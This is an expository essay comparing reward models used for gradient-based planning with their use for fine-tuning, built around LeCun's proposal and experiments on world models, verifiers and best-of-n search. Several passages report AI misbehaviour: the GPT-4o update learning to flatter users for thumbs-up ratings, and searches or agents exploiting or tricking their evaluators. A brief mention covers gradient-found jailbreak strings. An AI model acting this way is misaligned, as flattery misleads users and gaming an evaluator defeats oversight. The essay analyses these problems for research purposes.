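A thumbs-up records whether a user liked an answer at that moment. Flattery can earn one even when honest criticism would have helped more, so training a policy on this signal can teach it to flatter. OpenAI is more cautious about the cause, writing that each change had looked beneficial on its own but "may have played a part" once they were combined. Its account doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes, or include a curve showing quality falling as the score rose.

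*gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, who had worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI, calling the use of thumbs-up data "risky." Lowe added that he didn't think people understood all the ways it could go wrong.

According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some expert testers felt before the release that the updated model was slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because trials with a small group of users had gone well. Those trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to training. A model that had learned to earn approval by flattery would probably do well in them.

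## LeCun's case for planning by optimisation

Yann LeCun said in March 2024 that a reward model would be more efficient for planning than for fine-tuning. In the planning he proposed, the system adjusts an internal representation of the answer by following the gradient of its score, and writes the text only afterwards. The searches described so far instead compare pieces of text that a language model has already written.

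### The argument in five steps

LeCun's remark is a single sentence in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, but it follows about a quarter of an hour of argument:

1. A reward model is an objective function. It returns a number for how good an answer is, which is what a planner needs.
2. A system can search for the answer with the best value of an objective while it is answering, after training has finished.
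3. The search should take place in a continuous space, where gradients show how to improve an answer. Generating many texts and choosing the best is "incredibly wasteful", because the language model has to run once for every candidate.
4. Reinforcement learning needs too many samples, so developers should use it as little as possible.
5. It would therefore be more efficient to use the reward model for planning than for fine-tuning.

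LeCun's claim differs from most of the research on planning in the third step. Good results for best-of-n don't support his claim, because he calls that method wasteful.

The fourth step supports planning less than it seems to. Much of that inefficiency arises because text is discrete, so continuous answers would make both fine-tuning and planning more efficient. Clark and colleagues found this when fine-tuning an image generator. Fine-tuning also does not always need reinforcement learning, since direct preference optimization works without it. LeCun says in the interview that human feedback made the difference in RLHF, and that some ways of using it are purely supervised.

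Another reason LeCun prefers planning is that an optimiser can take more steps on a hard question. A language model uses the same amount of computation on every token, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible to answer. Models that write out their reasoning can also do more computation on hard questions, by writing more tokens, but LeCun wants the extra work to happen before the system puts anything into words.

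### From prompt to answer

LeCun describes the scorer as an energy-based model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the energy. The energy is zero if the answer suits the prompt and large if it doesn't. Reversing the sign of a reward model's score gives something similar, except that Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. A planner could use them to rank versions of an answer, but not to decide when one was good enough to stop searching.

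The system would answer a prompt as follows:

1. An encoder turns the prompt into a representation, which is a list of numbers.
2. A predictor uses it to produce a first representation of the answer, z.
3. The scoring network computes the energy of z for this prompt.
4. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the energy with respect to each number in z. The software moves z a small step in the direction that lowers the energy, and leaves every network's parameters unchanged.
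5. The software repeats the scoring and the update until the energy is low enough or the time runs out.
6. A decoder, which LeCun says can be a very simple language model, turns z into text.

Suppose the representation of a reply to the dinner invitation contains only two numbers, one for how clearly it declines and one for how warm it is, and the energy is (clarity − 1)² + (warmth − 2)². The predictor starts with a clear but cold refusal (clarity 1, warmth 0), so the energy is 4. The gradient is 0 for clarity and −4 for warmth. With a step size of 0.25, the first update raises the warmth to 1 and lowers the energy to 1. Two more updates bring the warmth to 1.75 and the energy to about 0.06. The decoder then writes a warm refusal, which could be in French or English because the representation doesn't depend on the language.

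Planning by optimisation comes from model predictive control, a method for controlling machines. The planner uses a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. It searches for the sequence of actions with the best predicted outcome, carries out the first action or first few, observes the result and plans again. LeCun recommends this over reinforcement learning, which he would use only when the world model or the objective turns out to be wrong.

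A robot benefits from replanning because after each move it can check whether its prediction was right. An assistant writing a single reply gets no such feedback, so if its scorer misjudges the reply, nothing reveals the mistake until the user reads the reply.

LeCun set out the full design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Its planner minimises a cost made up of an intrinsic cost, which the designers fix, and a trained critic's prediction of future intrinsic cost. The world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a representation of the missing or future part of its input and leaves out details it can't predict, such as the texture of a carpet. According to *VJEPA* (2026), the 2022 proposal was meant to support planning without explicit reward modelling. The 2024 remark therefore applies the design to a scorer that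 the original did not depend on.

LeCun maintains this view in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation. He calls producing many token sequences and rating them a "very primitive" kind of search, and says search should take place in an abstract, continuous space. He also says that most interesting search problems are intractable and that no single search method suits them all.

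### The same gradient finds improvements and errors

Gradients have an advantage over random search that grows with the size of the representation. For example, a reward model's last layer might multiply 4,096 numbers by weights that are each either 0.01 or −0.01, then add up the results. If the software changes each number by 0.05 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.03 points. If it changes each number by 0.05 in the direction given by the gradient, which takes one gradient calculation, all the changes add up and the score rises by 4,096 × 0.01 × 0.05, or about 2 points, which is 64 times as much.

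The software's two-point gain is also larger than the warm dinner reply's lead over the curt one, but the tiny changes that produced it may not have made the reply any warmer. Image classifiers have the same weakness. An attacker who follows the gradient can make a classifier mistake one object for another with a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

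If a score is the sum of true quality and an error, its gradient is the sum of their gradients:

∇score = ∇quality + ∇error

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this equation to explain why a scorer can compare plans well but be a poor guide to improving them. Suppose an answer's quality is z and its score is z + 0.01 × sin(1000z). The error never exceeds 0.01, so the scorer correctly ranks any two answers whose quality differs by more than 0.02. But the slope of the score is 1 + 10 × cos(1000z), which ranges from −9 to 11. At many points the gradient leads towards worse answers, and a search that follows it soon gets stuck at a local maximum.

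Gradient-based planning therefore requires a reward model whose slope is right everywhere the search goes, whereas best-of-n requires the right order and reinforcement learning requires useful gaps between scores. Training on raters' choices never tests whether the slope is right.

One of LeCun's own complaints about language models illustrates this problem. He says that a seemingly random string of characters in a prompt can make a model abandon its usual behaviour. Zou, Wang and colleagues used gradients to find such strings in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). A planner that follows gradients through a learned scorer runs a similar search, though nobody intends it as an attack.

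### Ratings cover text, not representations

A reward model learns to score text from people's ratings, but LeCun's planner needs a score for a list of numbers that may not correspond to any text yet.

The list of numbers that the reward model's last layer reads would be the easiest place to search, but the score has no maximum there. The score is a weighted sum of those numbers, so moving further in the direction of the weights always raises it, even after the list has stopped matching anything a person could write. Searching an earlier layer avoids this unlimited linear increase, but the search can still leave the region that real answers occupy.

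Developers could train a scorer for representations by encoding each rated answer and attaching its rating, but the scorer would have no training data for the representations that lie between those of real answers. They could also decode an optimised representation, score the resulting text with an ordinary reward model, and discard the representation if the two scores disagree. That check would catch a representation that only the new scorer overrates, but would miss errors that both scorers share.

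The decoder, a language model trained to write fluent text, might also turn a strange representation into an ordinary reply that has little to do with it. The reply would be harmless, but the optimisation would have achieved nothing.

LeCun also points out that a scorer trained only on good answers could give every answer an energy of zero. One remedy is contrastive training, which also shows the scorer bad answers and raises their energy. LeCun says this takes a "gigantic" number of bad examples when there are many possible answers, and he names RLHF's reward models as a case of contrastive training. The Bradley-Terry loss is contrastive, but it acts directly only on the answers in the comparisons, while a gradient search can end up far from all of them.

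LeCun prefers regularised training, which lowers the energy of good examples and adds a term to the loss that limits how much of the space can have low energy. Lowering the energy in one place then raises it elsewhere, so training doesn't need bad examples. He compares this to a language model's probabilities, which must add up to 1, so making one word more likely makes others less likely. Direct preference optimization has a similar built-in limit, because the probability ratio behind its implied score always averages 1 over the reference model's answers and so can't be high everywhere.

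Regularised training would answer part of the objection, but it also weakens the first step of LeCun's argument, because existing reward models are contrastive and so aren't the energy functions he would choose to plan with. His evidence for regularised training comes from images and video, where the energy measures how well one representation predicts another, which is different from how highly people would rate a reply. Regularisation also limits the volume of space that has low energy without determining which unrated answers should fall in that space.

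### What robot planners do

The best-known test of LeCun's design is V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model from Meta with a 300-million-parameter predictor. It learned to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements from less than 62 hours of unlabelled video. The user supplies a picture of the goal, and the energy is the distance between that picture's representation and the one the model predicts will follow from an action. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) compares it with Octo, a model that was trained to imitate demonstrations and picks its movements without a search. The figures are averages over ten attempts in each of two laboratories.

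| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These results support planning with a learned energy, but the planner uses the cross-entropy method rather than gradients. This method draws random actions, keeps those with the lowest energy, centres the next draw on them and repeats. V-JEPA 2-AC draws 800 samples in each of 10 rounds and takes 16 seconds to choose an action. The search takes place in a continuous space, as LeCun recommends, but it finds good actions by generating many and selecting the best. *V-JEPA 2* reports that the energy is fairly smooth near the right action and mentions gradient-based planning only as a possible improvement.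 *RoboJEPA* (2026), which trained a predictor with 8 billion parameters, also plans with the cross-entropy method.

In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), Agrawal, Kalra, LeCun and colleagues compared a world model's predictions with what happened in a simulated maze. Gradient-based planning steadily lowered the predicted distance to the goal but didn't bring the simulated agent closer. With the cross-entropy method, the predictions closely matched the results. They suggest that gradients lead the planner into states unlike any in the training data, and that training does nothing to make the model's gradients reliable.

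They tried two remedies. One was to run the planner, record in the simulator what its actions led to, and train the world model on the results, but this did not improve gradient-based planning. The other, adversarial training, worked. For each training example, the software finds the small change to the state or action that most increases the model's prediction error, then trains the model to predict correctly despite that change. This smoothed the energy, and gradient-based planning then matched or beat the cross-entropy method on six simulated tasks and one with real recordings of human movement, in a tenth of the time. For reward models, the failure of the first remedy suggests that fresh ratings of optimised answers may not be enough to make gradient-based planning work. Adversarial training is also harder to apply to reward models, because somebody has to know the right score for the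 altered answer.

A world model takes a state and an action, and a planner can compute a gradient for either. In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) found that a tiny change to almost any state, chosen by gradient, could make the model predict that the goal was one step away. Gradients with respect to actions caused fewer problems. Their planner therefore ignores the state gradients most of the time, adds random noise to the states to escape dead ends, and occasionally runs a few ordinary gradient steps to keep the plan consistent. On long tasks it succeeded up to 10% more often than other planners, in less than half the time.

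Experiments on world models give a reason to expect problems with LeCun's proposal for text. His planner would adjust the representation of an answer, which resembles a state more than an action. The equivalent of an action in text would be the choice of a token, which is discrete and has no gradient. A representation built for this kind of planning might be less fragile.

### When to stop following the gradient

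Liu, Fang and colleagues measured how long a gradient search stays useful. The search lowers the distance to the target that the world model predicts. They ran it from 720 saved situations of a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, then carried out the plans and measured how far from the target the robot ended up.

| Search | Actual error |
|---|---|
| No gradient steps | 25.3 |
| 10 steps | 23.0 |
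| 30 steps | 22.8 |
| 90 steps | 23.4 |
| Best of 100 learned proposals, no gradient steps | 20.2 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the first ten steps. After that, the predicted error kept falling, but the gap between predicted and actual error roughly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. Optimising with gradients therefore led to over-optimisation, just as drawing more samples did.

After the long search, the world model was also no better than chance at picking the best result. When it chose among the results of eight separate gradient searches, it picked the truly best one 12.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. When it chose among eight plans proposed by a separate network, it picked the best 22.0% of the time. Both tests used the same world model, but each gradient search had moved towards plans that the model evaluated wrongly.

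The last row of the table doesn't compare sampling with gradients on equal terms, because the proposing network had learned from recorded movements which actions lead to which results. The full CriticJEPA method can also take a few gradient steps from each proposal, with a penalty for moving away from it, before choosing the best. The penalty has the same purpose as the KL penalty in RLHF.

Other results also support short searches. *LeWAM* (2026) plans with five gradient steps and finds that more steps don't improve results on a task where a robot pushes a block. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) reached its goals in 96.5% of attempts with ten steps of L-BFGS, an optimiser that also estimates how the slope is changing. Twenty steps of Adam, the optimiser commonly used to train networks, reached 93.0%.

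*Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) questions whether these tasks need a search. It describes a network trained to produce the action directly, which succeeded more often than sampling or gradient planners in all four environments. Like a fine-tuned policy, this network replaces a search with a trained response. The result shows that a continuous space and a differentiable model don't by themselves make planning the better choice.

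In most of these experiments, the energy is the distance to a known goal. A dinner reply has no goal image to compare it with, so the scorer would have to capture everything people like about a reply. Its errors would also be harder to find, because no simulator can show how good the reply was.

### What text planners do

Researchers had tried gradient search on text well before the interview. In *COLD Decoding* (2022), Qin, Welleck and colleagues replaced each token with a list of adjustable numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary. The energy combined fluency, as measured by a language model, with constraints such as including certain words. The software followed the gradient, adding some random noise, then converted the lists back into tokens. The method could apply new constraints without new training, but its energy didn't come from human ratings.

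*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025), by Gladstone and colleagues, builds the search into training. The network starts with random numbers as its prediction, scores the prediction together with the context, and improves it by gradient descent. Training backpropagates through these steps, so the network learns gradients that lead to good predictions, which ordinary reward models never learn. For text, each prediction is a probability distribution over the next token, so the network doesn't plan a whole answer before writing. It also learns from ordinary text rather than ratings.

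The experiments closest to LeCun's remark use reward models trained on human preferences. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) tests two methods that search among pre-logits, the lists of numbers that a language model's last layer turns into token probabilities. Changing a pre-logit can change which token comes next.

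RE-Control, an earlier method by Kong and colleagues, trains a value function to predict the final reward from the pre-logit. As the model writes, RE-Control adjusts the pre-logit by gradient ascent to increase the predicted reward. The value function needs its own training data, so Kong and colleagues collected answers to 349,000 prompts.

Kanai and colleagues' own method, AISP, uses no gradient. It adds random noise to the pre-logit at every token, generates 32 answers and scores them with the reward model. It then averages the noise from those answers, giving more weight to high-scoring ones, and centres the next round's noise on this average. After 32 rounds, it returns the best of the 1,024 answers. With a single round and all the weight on the top answer, it would be the same as best-of-n.

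The table shows average scores on prompts from SHP, a set of human preferences collected from Reddit. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred AISP's answer and the share in which it preferred best-of-1,024's, with ties left out.

| Language model | Best-of-1,024 | RE-Control | AISP | GPT-4's preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −2.38 | −9.28 | −1.39 | 51% to 42% |
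| Vicuna-7B | −1.78 | −5.67 | −1.46 | 35% to 34% |
| Gemma-3-4B | −3.43 | −9.97 | −2.39 | 53% to 41% |

RE-Control, which uses gradients of a learned value function to steer an answer as the model generates it, scored far below best-of-n here and in all nine other combinations of prompts, language model and reward model. But best-of-n generated 1,024 answers, so the results don't show that gradients are worse for the same amount of computation.

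AISP scored higher than ordinary best-of-n in all 12 combinations, which supports LeCun's view that a search can do better by refining its answers than by drawing them all independently. The result also supports searching in a continuous space, but not his preference for gradients, and AISP still has to generate every candidate in full. The gain in quality looks smaller than the gain in score. GPT-4 preferred AISP's answers in nine of the 12 combinations, preferred best-of-n's in one and was evenly split in two. With 100 prompts per trial, the margins were often small enough that they could be chance.

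LeCun proposes a planner that would optimise a representation of the whole answer against a model of human ratings, then decode that representation. None of these four methods does all of this, and his claim of greater efficiency is a prediction about such a system. The closest methods either avoid using the reward model's gradient or perform badly because they follow a substitute for it.

### Guardrails inside the objective

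LeCun also thinks planning would make AI systems safer. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design". He contrasted these with language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning.

In the podcast interview, LeCun says that fine-tuning might cover 80% of the questions people ask, but the rest are so varied that no training set can include them all, and a model may behave badly on any it hasn't seen. A planner would evaluate its objective on every prompt, however unusual, so it would always apply any guardrails the objective contained, such as a penalty for toxic or dangerous answers. Everybody could share a basic set of guardrails, and communities could add their own.

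A planner could combine the costs by adding them up:

total energy = task energy + w × guardrail energy

If a dangerous answer's task energy is 5 lower than a safe answer's and its guardrail energy is 1 higher, the planner chooses the dangerous answer whenever the guardrail weight w is less than 5. The planner could instead reject every answer whose guardrail energy exceeds a limit, however low its task energy.

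Such limits work well for things that a program can measure. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner searches only over movements of up to about 13 centimetres at a time, and no prompt or picture can change that. But no simple formula can measure whether a reply is toxic or dangerous, so a guardrail against such replies would have to be a learned scorer. That scorer would also have a limited training set that misses unusual cases, and the planner would search for answers that it scores highly. The guardrail would then have the same problem that LeCun finds in fine-tuned models.

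LeCun wants guardrails in open-source systems, but anyone who runs such a system could delete a separate guardrail term from its objective. People can also remove safety training from an open model, but only by training it again.

In a 2023 essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made the broader objection that LeCun's 2022 design "has an unsolved technical alignment problem". The system's goals in that design depend on the intrinsic cost, which its designers have to write. Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write one that would make a highly capable planner care about people. The critic adds to the risk, because it learns to predict the intrinsic cost from experience and may generalise in ways its designers didn't expect.

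In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun says that even if AI systems become better researchers than people, "we will still be their boss" and tell them what to work on. This only partly answers Byrnes's question, because choosing a task doesn't ensure that the cost function captures what the person meant by it.

Alex Turner, another safety researcher, objects to any design in which an agent aims to find plans that an evaluator rates highly. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), which isn't specifically about LeCun, he argues that a plan that tricks the evaluator serves this aim as well as a good plan does. A more capable agent is better at finding such tricks, so the evaluator would have to withstand a search by something at least as clever as itself. Turner would rather have agents that care about the outcome directly. Such an agent may still compare plans, but it has no reason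 to want a mistaken evaluation, because the mistake wouldn't bring about the outcome it cares about.

The robot experiments give this argument some support, since long searches found plans that the world model overrated, without any intent to deceive. They also suggest a reply, because the planner did better when it chose among plans similar to those in its training data, or took only a few gradient steps from them. A planner restricted in this way has less opportunity to exploit its evaluator, but it is also less likely to find a good answer that nobody has thought of.

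Turner's alternative doesn't explain how training could produce an agent that cares about the right outcome. Fine-tuning with a reward model doesn't guarantee such an agent, because the policy learns from the same imperfect evaluations that a planner would use. If the reward model overrates flattery, a planner will search for flattering answers, and a fine-tuned policy will learn to write them without searching.

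## Which use is more efficient

Fine-tuning takes less total computation than planning if the model will answer enough prompts to make up for the computation used in training. Planning takes less if the model will answer few prompts or its reward model changes often. The number of prompts needed to justify fine-tuning depends on how much search planning requires to match a fine-tuned model.

### One reward model used both ways

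OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) tried both uses of the same reward model in a system that answered questions by browsing the web. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 demonstrations of people searching, quoting from pages and writing an answer. Then they trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons between answers, and used it both as the reward for PPO and to pick the best of 64 answers.

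The baseline was the 175-billion-parameter model trained only on the demonstrations. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the baseline's in 68% of comparisons, and the PPO-trained model's answers to the baseline's in 58%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these are leads of 0.75 and 0.32 points, so best-of-64 gained more than twice as much as PPO.

It also used far more computation, since it researched and wrote 64 answers to each question while the PPO-trained model wrote one. Nakano and colleagues give this as one of several possible reasons for the result. Another is that browsing is unpredictable, so a system with many attempts can visit more websites and judge afterwards which ones helped. That advantage wouldn't apply to the dinner reply, where every attempt starts from the same information.

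They also suspect that PPO could exploit the reward model more easily because the model was trained mostly on answers from the baseline and best-of-n. PPO has many settings to tune, while best-of-n has hardly any. Carefully tuning the baseline's sampling temperature and number of training passes closed much of the gap the team had first seen between it and PPO.

Running best-of-n on the PPO-trained model was little better than running it on the baseline. Both uses exploit errors in the same reward model, and PPO makes a model's answers more alike, so best-of-n has less variety to choose from. PPO helped somewhat when less computation was available for answering.

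The team also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more samples. Efficient combinations were 4 samples from a model with 760 million parameters, 16 from one with 13 billion, and 64 from one with 175 billion. Moderate sampling was generally an efficient use of computation, but drawing a huge number of samples from a small model was not.

### Small models with a verifier

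Another OpenAI result looks like stronger evidence for planning. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on written solutions to school mathematics problems, then sampled 100 solutions from it for each training problem. They trained a second network of the same size to predict which of these solutions were right. On new problems, the first network wrote 100 solutions and the second chose one. This pair slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that was fine-tuned the same way and gave a single answer.

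The second network is a verifier, not a model of human ratings. Its training labels came from comparing each final answer with the known solution, and its score estimates the probability that a solution is correct. Disagreement between raters therefore didn't limit its accuracy, whereas a reward model for dinner replies has no answer key to learn from.

The experiment also did not compare two uses of the same verifier, because the large model learned from written solutions and nobody fine-tuned a model against the verifier.

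Searching with the small model also took more computation per problem. For solutions of equal length, writing and checking 100 of them with 6-billion-parameter networks takes 100 × (6 + 6) = 1,200 units, almost seven times the 175 units for one solution from the large model.

Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of solutions searched up to about 400 and then fell, as the search began to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. With few training problems, the verifier didn't help.

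In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) repeated the approach with much smaller models. They fine-tuned the models on 12.3 million synthetic problems with solutions written in Python, and trained verifiers to choose among 48 candidate solutions. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, the test set that Cobbe and colleagues introduced.

| Parameters in the model | One solution | Best of 48, with a verifier of equal size |
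|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 63.1% | 68.9% |
| 350 million | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 68.2% | 81.5% |

The smallest model with a verifier did about as well as the largest without one. By the same arithmetic as before, it needed 48 × (0.125 + 0.125) = 12 units of computation per solution, about nine times the 1.3 that the largest needed. A developer short of memory might still accept the extra computation.

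The two papers differ on where extra parameters help most. Cobbe and colleagues got better results with a large model and a small verifier than with a small model and a large verifier. In *TinyGSM*, enlarging the verifier from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters added 7.2 percentage points, while enlarging the model that wrote the solutions added 5.1. This matters for planning because a small verifier takes much less compute to run on every candidate.

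### How many attempts match reinforcement learning

In *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked how much search a model needs to match the same model after reinforcement learning. They compared pairs of open models from before and after training that rewarded correct answers. Each model made 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 attempts at a problem. Their main measure was pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts.

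On Math500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was compared with a version trained by reinforcement learning under 24 sampling settings. With 1, 2 or 4 attempts, the original model didn't catch up under any setting. It caught up under 2 settings with 8 attempts and under 13 with 16. Reinforcement learning was therefore most useful when the model had only a few attempts.

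The team then added more elaborate searches, including tree search and methods that repeatedly resample parts of a solution. At every budget, the original model could do at least as well as the trained model with some method. But the same number of attempts can take different amounts of computation, and eight runs of the elaborate searches used most of the 461 GPU-hours spent on this model and test.

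Sun and colleagues summarise the exchange rate between training and search as

N_original ≈ α × (N_trained)^β,

where the two Ns are the numbers of attempts that give equal results. They set β at 0.6 for Math500 and at 1 for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and IFEval, a test of following instructions. If α were 4, an invented value, the original model would need 4 attempts to match one from the trained model. On Math500, it would need about 21 to match 16, so the benefit of training would almost disappear. On GPQA, it would need 64 to match 16.

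For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rule predicted pass@k to within 3.4 percentage points on average over four tests, although a simpler baseline was about as accurate. Its error rose to 5.0 points when the team allowed up to 64 attempts (256 on AIME). The team presents the rule as a description of one training recipe, not as a way to predict how other models will turn out. They also cite work in which a model trained with much longer reinforcement learning solved problems that the original model failed even with many samples.

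Pass@k also overstates how well search performs, because it assumes that the correct attempt will be recognised. The 1.3-billion-parameter model in *TinyGSM* produced at least one correct solution in 32 attempts on 94% of problems, but its verifier, choosing among 48 attempts, picked a correct one on only 81.5%. A reward model trained on human ratings has a harder task than that verifier, so search could need many more attempts to match reinforcement learning on chat than these results suggest.

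### Searching by the model's own probabilities

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) tested searches that use no reward and instead look for answers to which the model assigns a high probability. Beam search keeps the four most likely unfinished answers. Power sampling repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer, eventually drawing each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability raised to a power. With a power of 4, two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% would come up about 84% and 16% of the time.

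The team compared these searches with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The figures are percentages of problems solved with one final answer.

| Model and test | Original model | Beam search | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Math-500 | 58.3 | 69.2 | 65.8 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Minerva | 23.0 | 24.6 | 30.7 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Math-500 | 38.2 | 44.8 | 46.3 | 51.5 |
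| Llama-3.2-3B, Minerva | 10.8 | 15.4 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 29.5 | 30.0 | 27.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 27.6 | 26.7 | 24.4 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 9.4 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 16.6 |

On Math-500 and Minerva, at least one of the two searches matched or beat reinforcement learning in three of the four rows. On the competition problems in the last three rows, searching by probability barely changed accuracy or lowered it, while reinforcement learning raised it considerably. Low starting accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Power sampling raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on Minerva from 10.8% to 19.3%, while neither search added more than half a point to Qwen3-4B's 29.5% on AIME 2024. The last three rows differ from the others in both the model and the problems, so the results don't show which of the two made the searches fail.

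Mittal and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to maximise likelihood directly, changing only the reward. Qwen2.5-3B's score on Math-500 peaked at 63.5% and then fell to 19.6%, even though its likelihood score kept rising. Each extra token lowers the probability of a whole answer, so the model learned to give answers that were too short. Beam search and power sampling have similar objectives but avoided this problem because they use too little computation to optimise them that far.

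This experiment matched the training procedures but not the computation used for answering. Beam search added only a little time, while power sampling was considerably slower. The trained models had also learned from correct answers that neither search could use. The large gaps on hard problems are therefore evidence for the value of a good reward, and a search guided by a good reward might have closed them.

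### When training pays for itself

None of these experiments compares the computation used for training with the computation used to serve users. The following example does, using illustrative numbers in which one unit is the computation needed to generate one answer with the policy.

Suppose fine-tuning samples 1 million answers, and generating each one takes one unit of computation. Scoring it with a reward model of the same size takes another unit, as does running the reference model on it to calculate the KL penalty. Training the policy on the answer takes about three more, because the forward pass takes one and the backward pass takes about two. The total is about 6 units per answer, or about 6 million in total.

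Best-of-16 generates 16 answers and scores them all, which takes 32 units per prompt. The fine-tuned model takes 1 unit, or 31 fewer. Training it takes 6,000,000 units, so fine-tuning uses fewer units in total after 6,000,000 / 31, or about 194,000 prompts.

More generally, if training samples A answers and the reward model is s times the size of the policy, the two costs are equal after

A × (5 + s) / [n × (1 + s) − 1]

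prompts. The table keeps A at 1 million.

| Size of the reward model | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the policy | 1,500,000 | 307,000 | 73,000 |
| Equal to the policy | 857,000 | 194,000 | 47,000 |
| Three times the policy | 533,000 | 127,000 | 31,000 |

A larger reward model increases the compute needed for training, but it increases the compute needed for search even more. In TIGER, for example, the reward model was more than three times the size of the policy, so the extra compute for search would be hard to supply on every prompt.

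A service that answers a million prompts a day would reach 194,000 prompts in under five hours. One that answers a thousand a day would take more than six months. A person who runs a model at home and asks it 50 questions a day would take over ten years. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, searching on every prompt has to produce much better answers to justify the extra computation.

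Training can also take much more than 6 million units. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 answers to each question, so a single pass through its 144,000 questions would produce 9.2 million answers and raise the break-even point to about 1.8 million prompts. If a developer needs ten runs to find settings that work, the calculation should include all ten.

Changes to the reward model also favour planning, because a developer who searches can use a new reward model at once, while one who fine-tunes has to train the policy again. If the service in the example answers a thousand prompts a day and its reward model changes every month, it will answer only about 30,000 prompts between training runs, too few for fine-tuning to save as much compute as the training uses.

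The comparison assumes that best-of-16 and the fine-tuned model give equally good answers. Finding the number of samples that makes them equal takes an experiment. In *WebGPT*, some number of samples below 64 would have matched PPO, and a fair comparison would use that number. If 4 samples were enough instead of 16, the fine-tuned model would have to answer more than four times as many prompts before training became the more efficient choice.

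Developers can also limit search to hard prompts. If the assistant used best-of-16 for the hardest 5% and gave a single answer to the rest, the average extra computation would fall from 31 units to 1.55, and the break-even point would rise to 3.9 million prompts. Wei and colleagues call for searches that run only when a problem needs them. However, it is difficult to recognise a hard prompt before searching.

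### Waiting time and memory

Best-of-n can generate its candidates in parallel, but the user has to wait for the longest one. Suppose answers vary evenly between 100 and 300 tokens, with an average of 200. The longest of 16 will average about 288 tokens, so generating them takes 44% longer than generating a single answer, even with unlimited hardware. At 50 tokens a second, a single answer also starts to appear almost immediately, while a user of best-of-16 sees nothing for nearly six seconds, plus the time it takes to score the candidates.

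Counting operations can overstate how much time search takes on an otherwise idle machine. A processor generating a single answer spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, and it can often use the same parameters to generate several answers in little extra time. A busy server already processes many users' prompts together, so it doesn't have that spare capacity.

At the common two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter policy takes up 16 gigabytes, and a reward model of the same size takes another 16. Planning needs both in memory for as long as the service runs, plus working space for each candidate. Fine-tuning needs far more memory during training, but only the policy's 16 gigabytes afterwards. Planning saves memory when it replaces a much larger model. The two small networks used by Cobbe and colleagues would fit in 24 gigabytes, while the 175-billion-parameter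 model they replaced would need 350.

### Training for the best of several answers

Training a model to give one good answer can reduce the variety that a search depends on, so fine-tuning a model and then searching with it may not give the full benefit of both. This explains the disappointing result of combining them in *WebGPT*. Cobbe and colleagues saw the same effect with supervised fine-tuning. As training continued, the model's single answers kept improving, but the chance that at least one of 100 answers was correct peaked within the first few passes through the training data and then fell.

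Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, found the same pattern after using GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, training raised the share the model solved in one attempt from 21.1% to 25.7%, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 128 attempts from 54.1% to 51.6%. But in experiments by Mittal and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised the share of AIME 2024 problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in 16 attempts from 45.6% to 66.7%.

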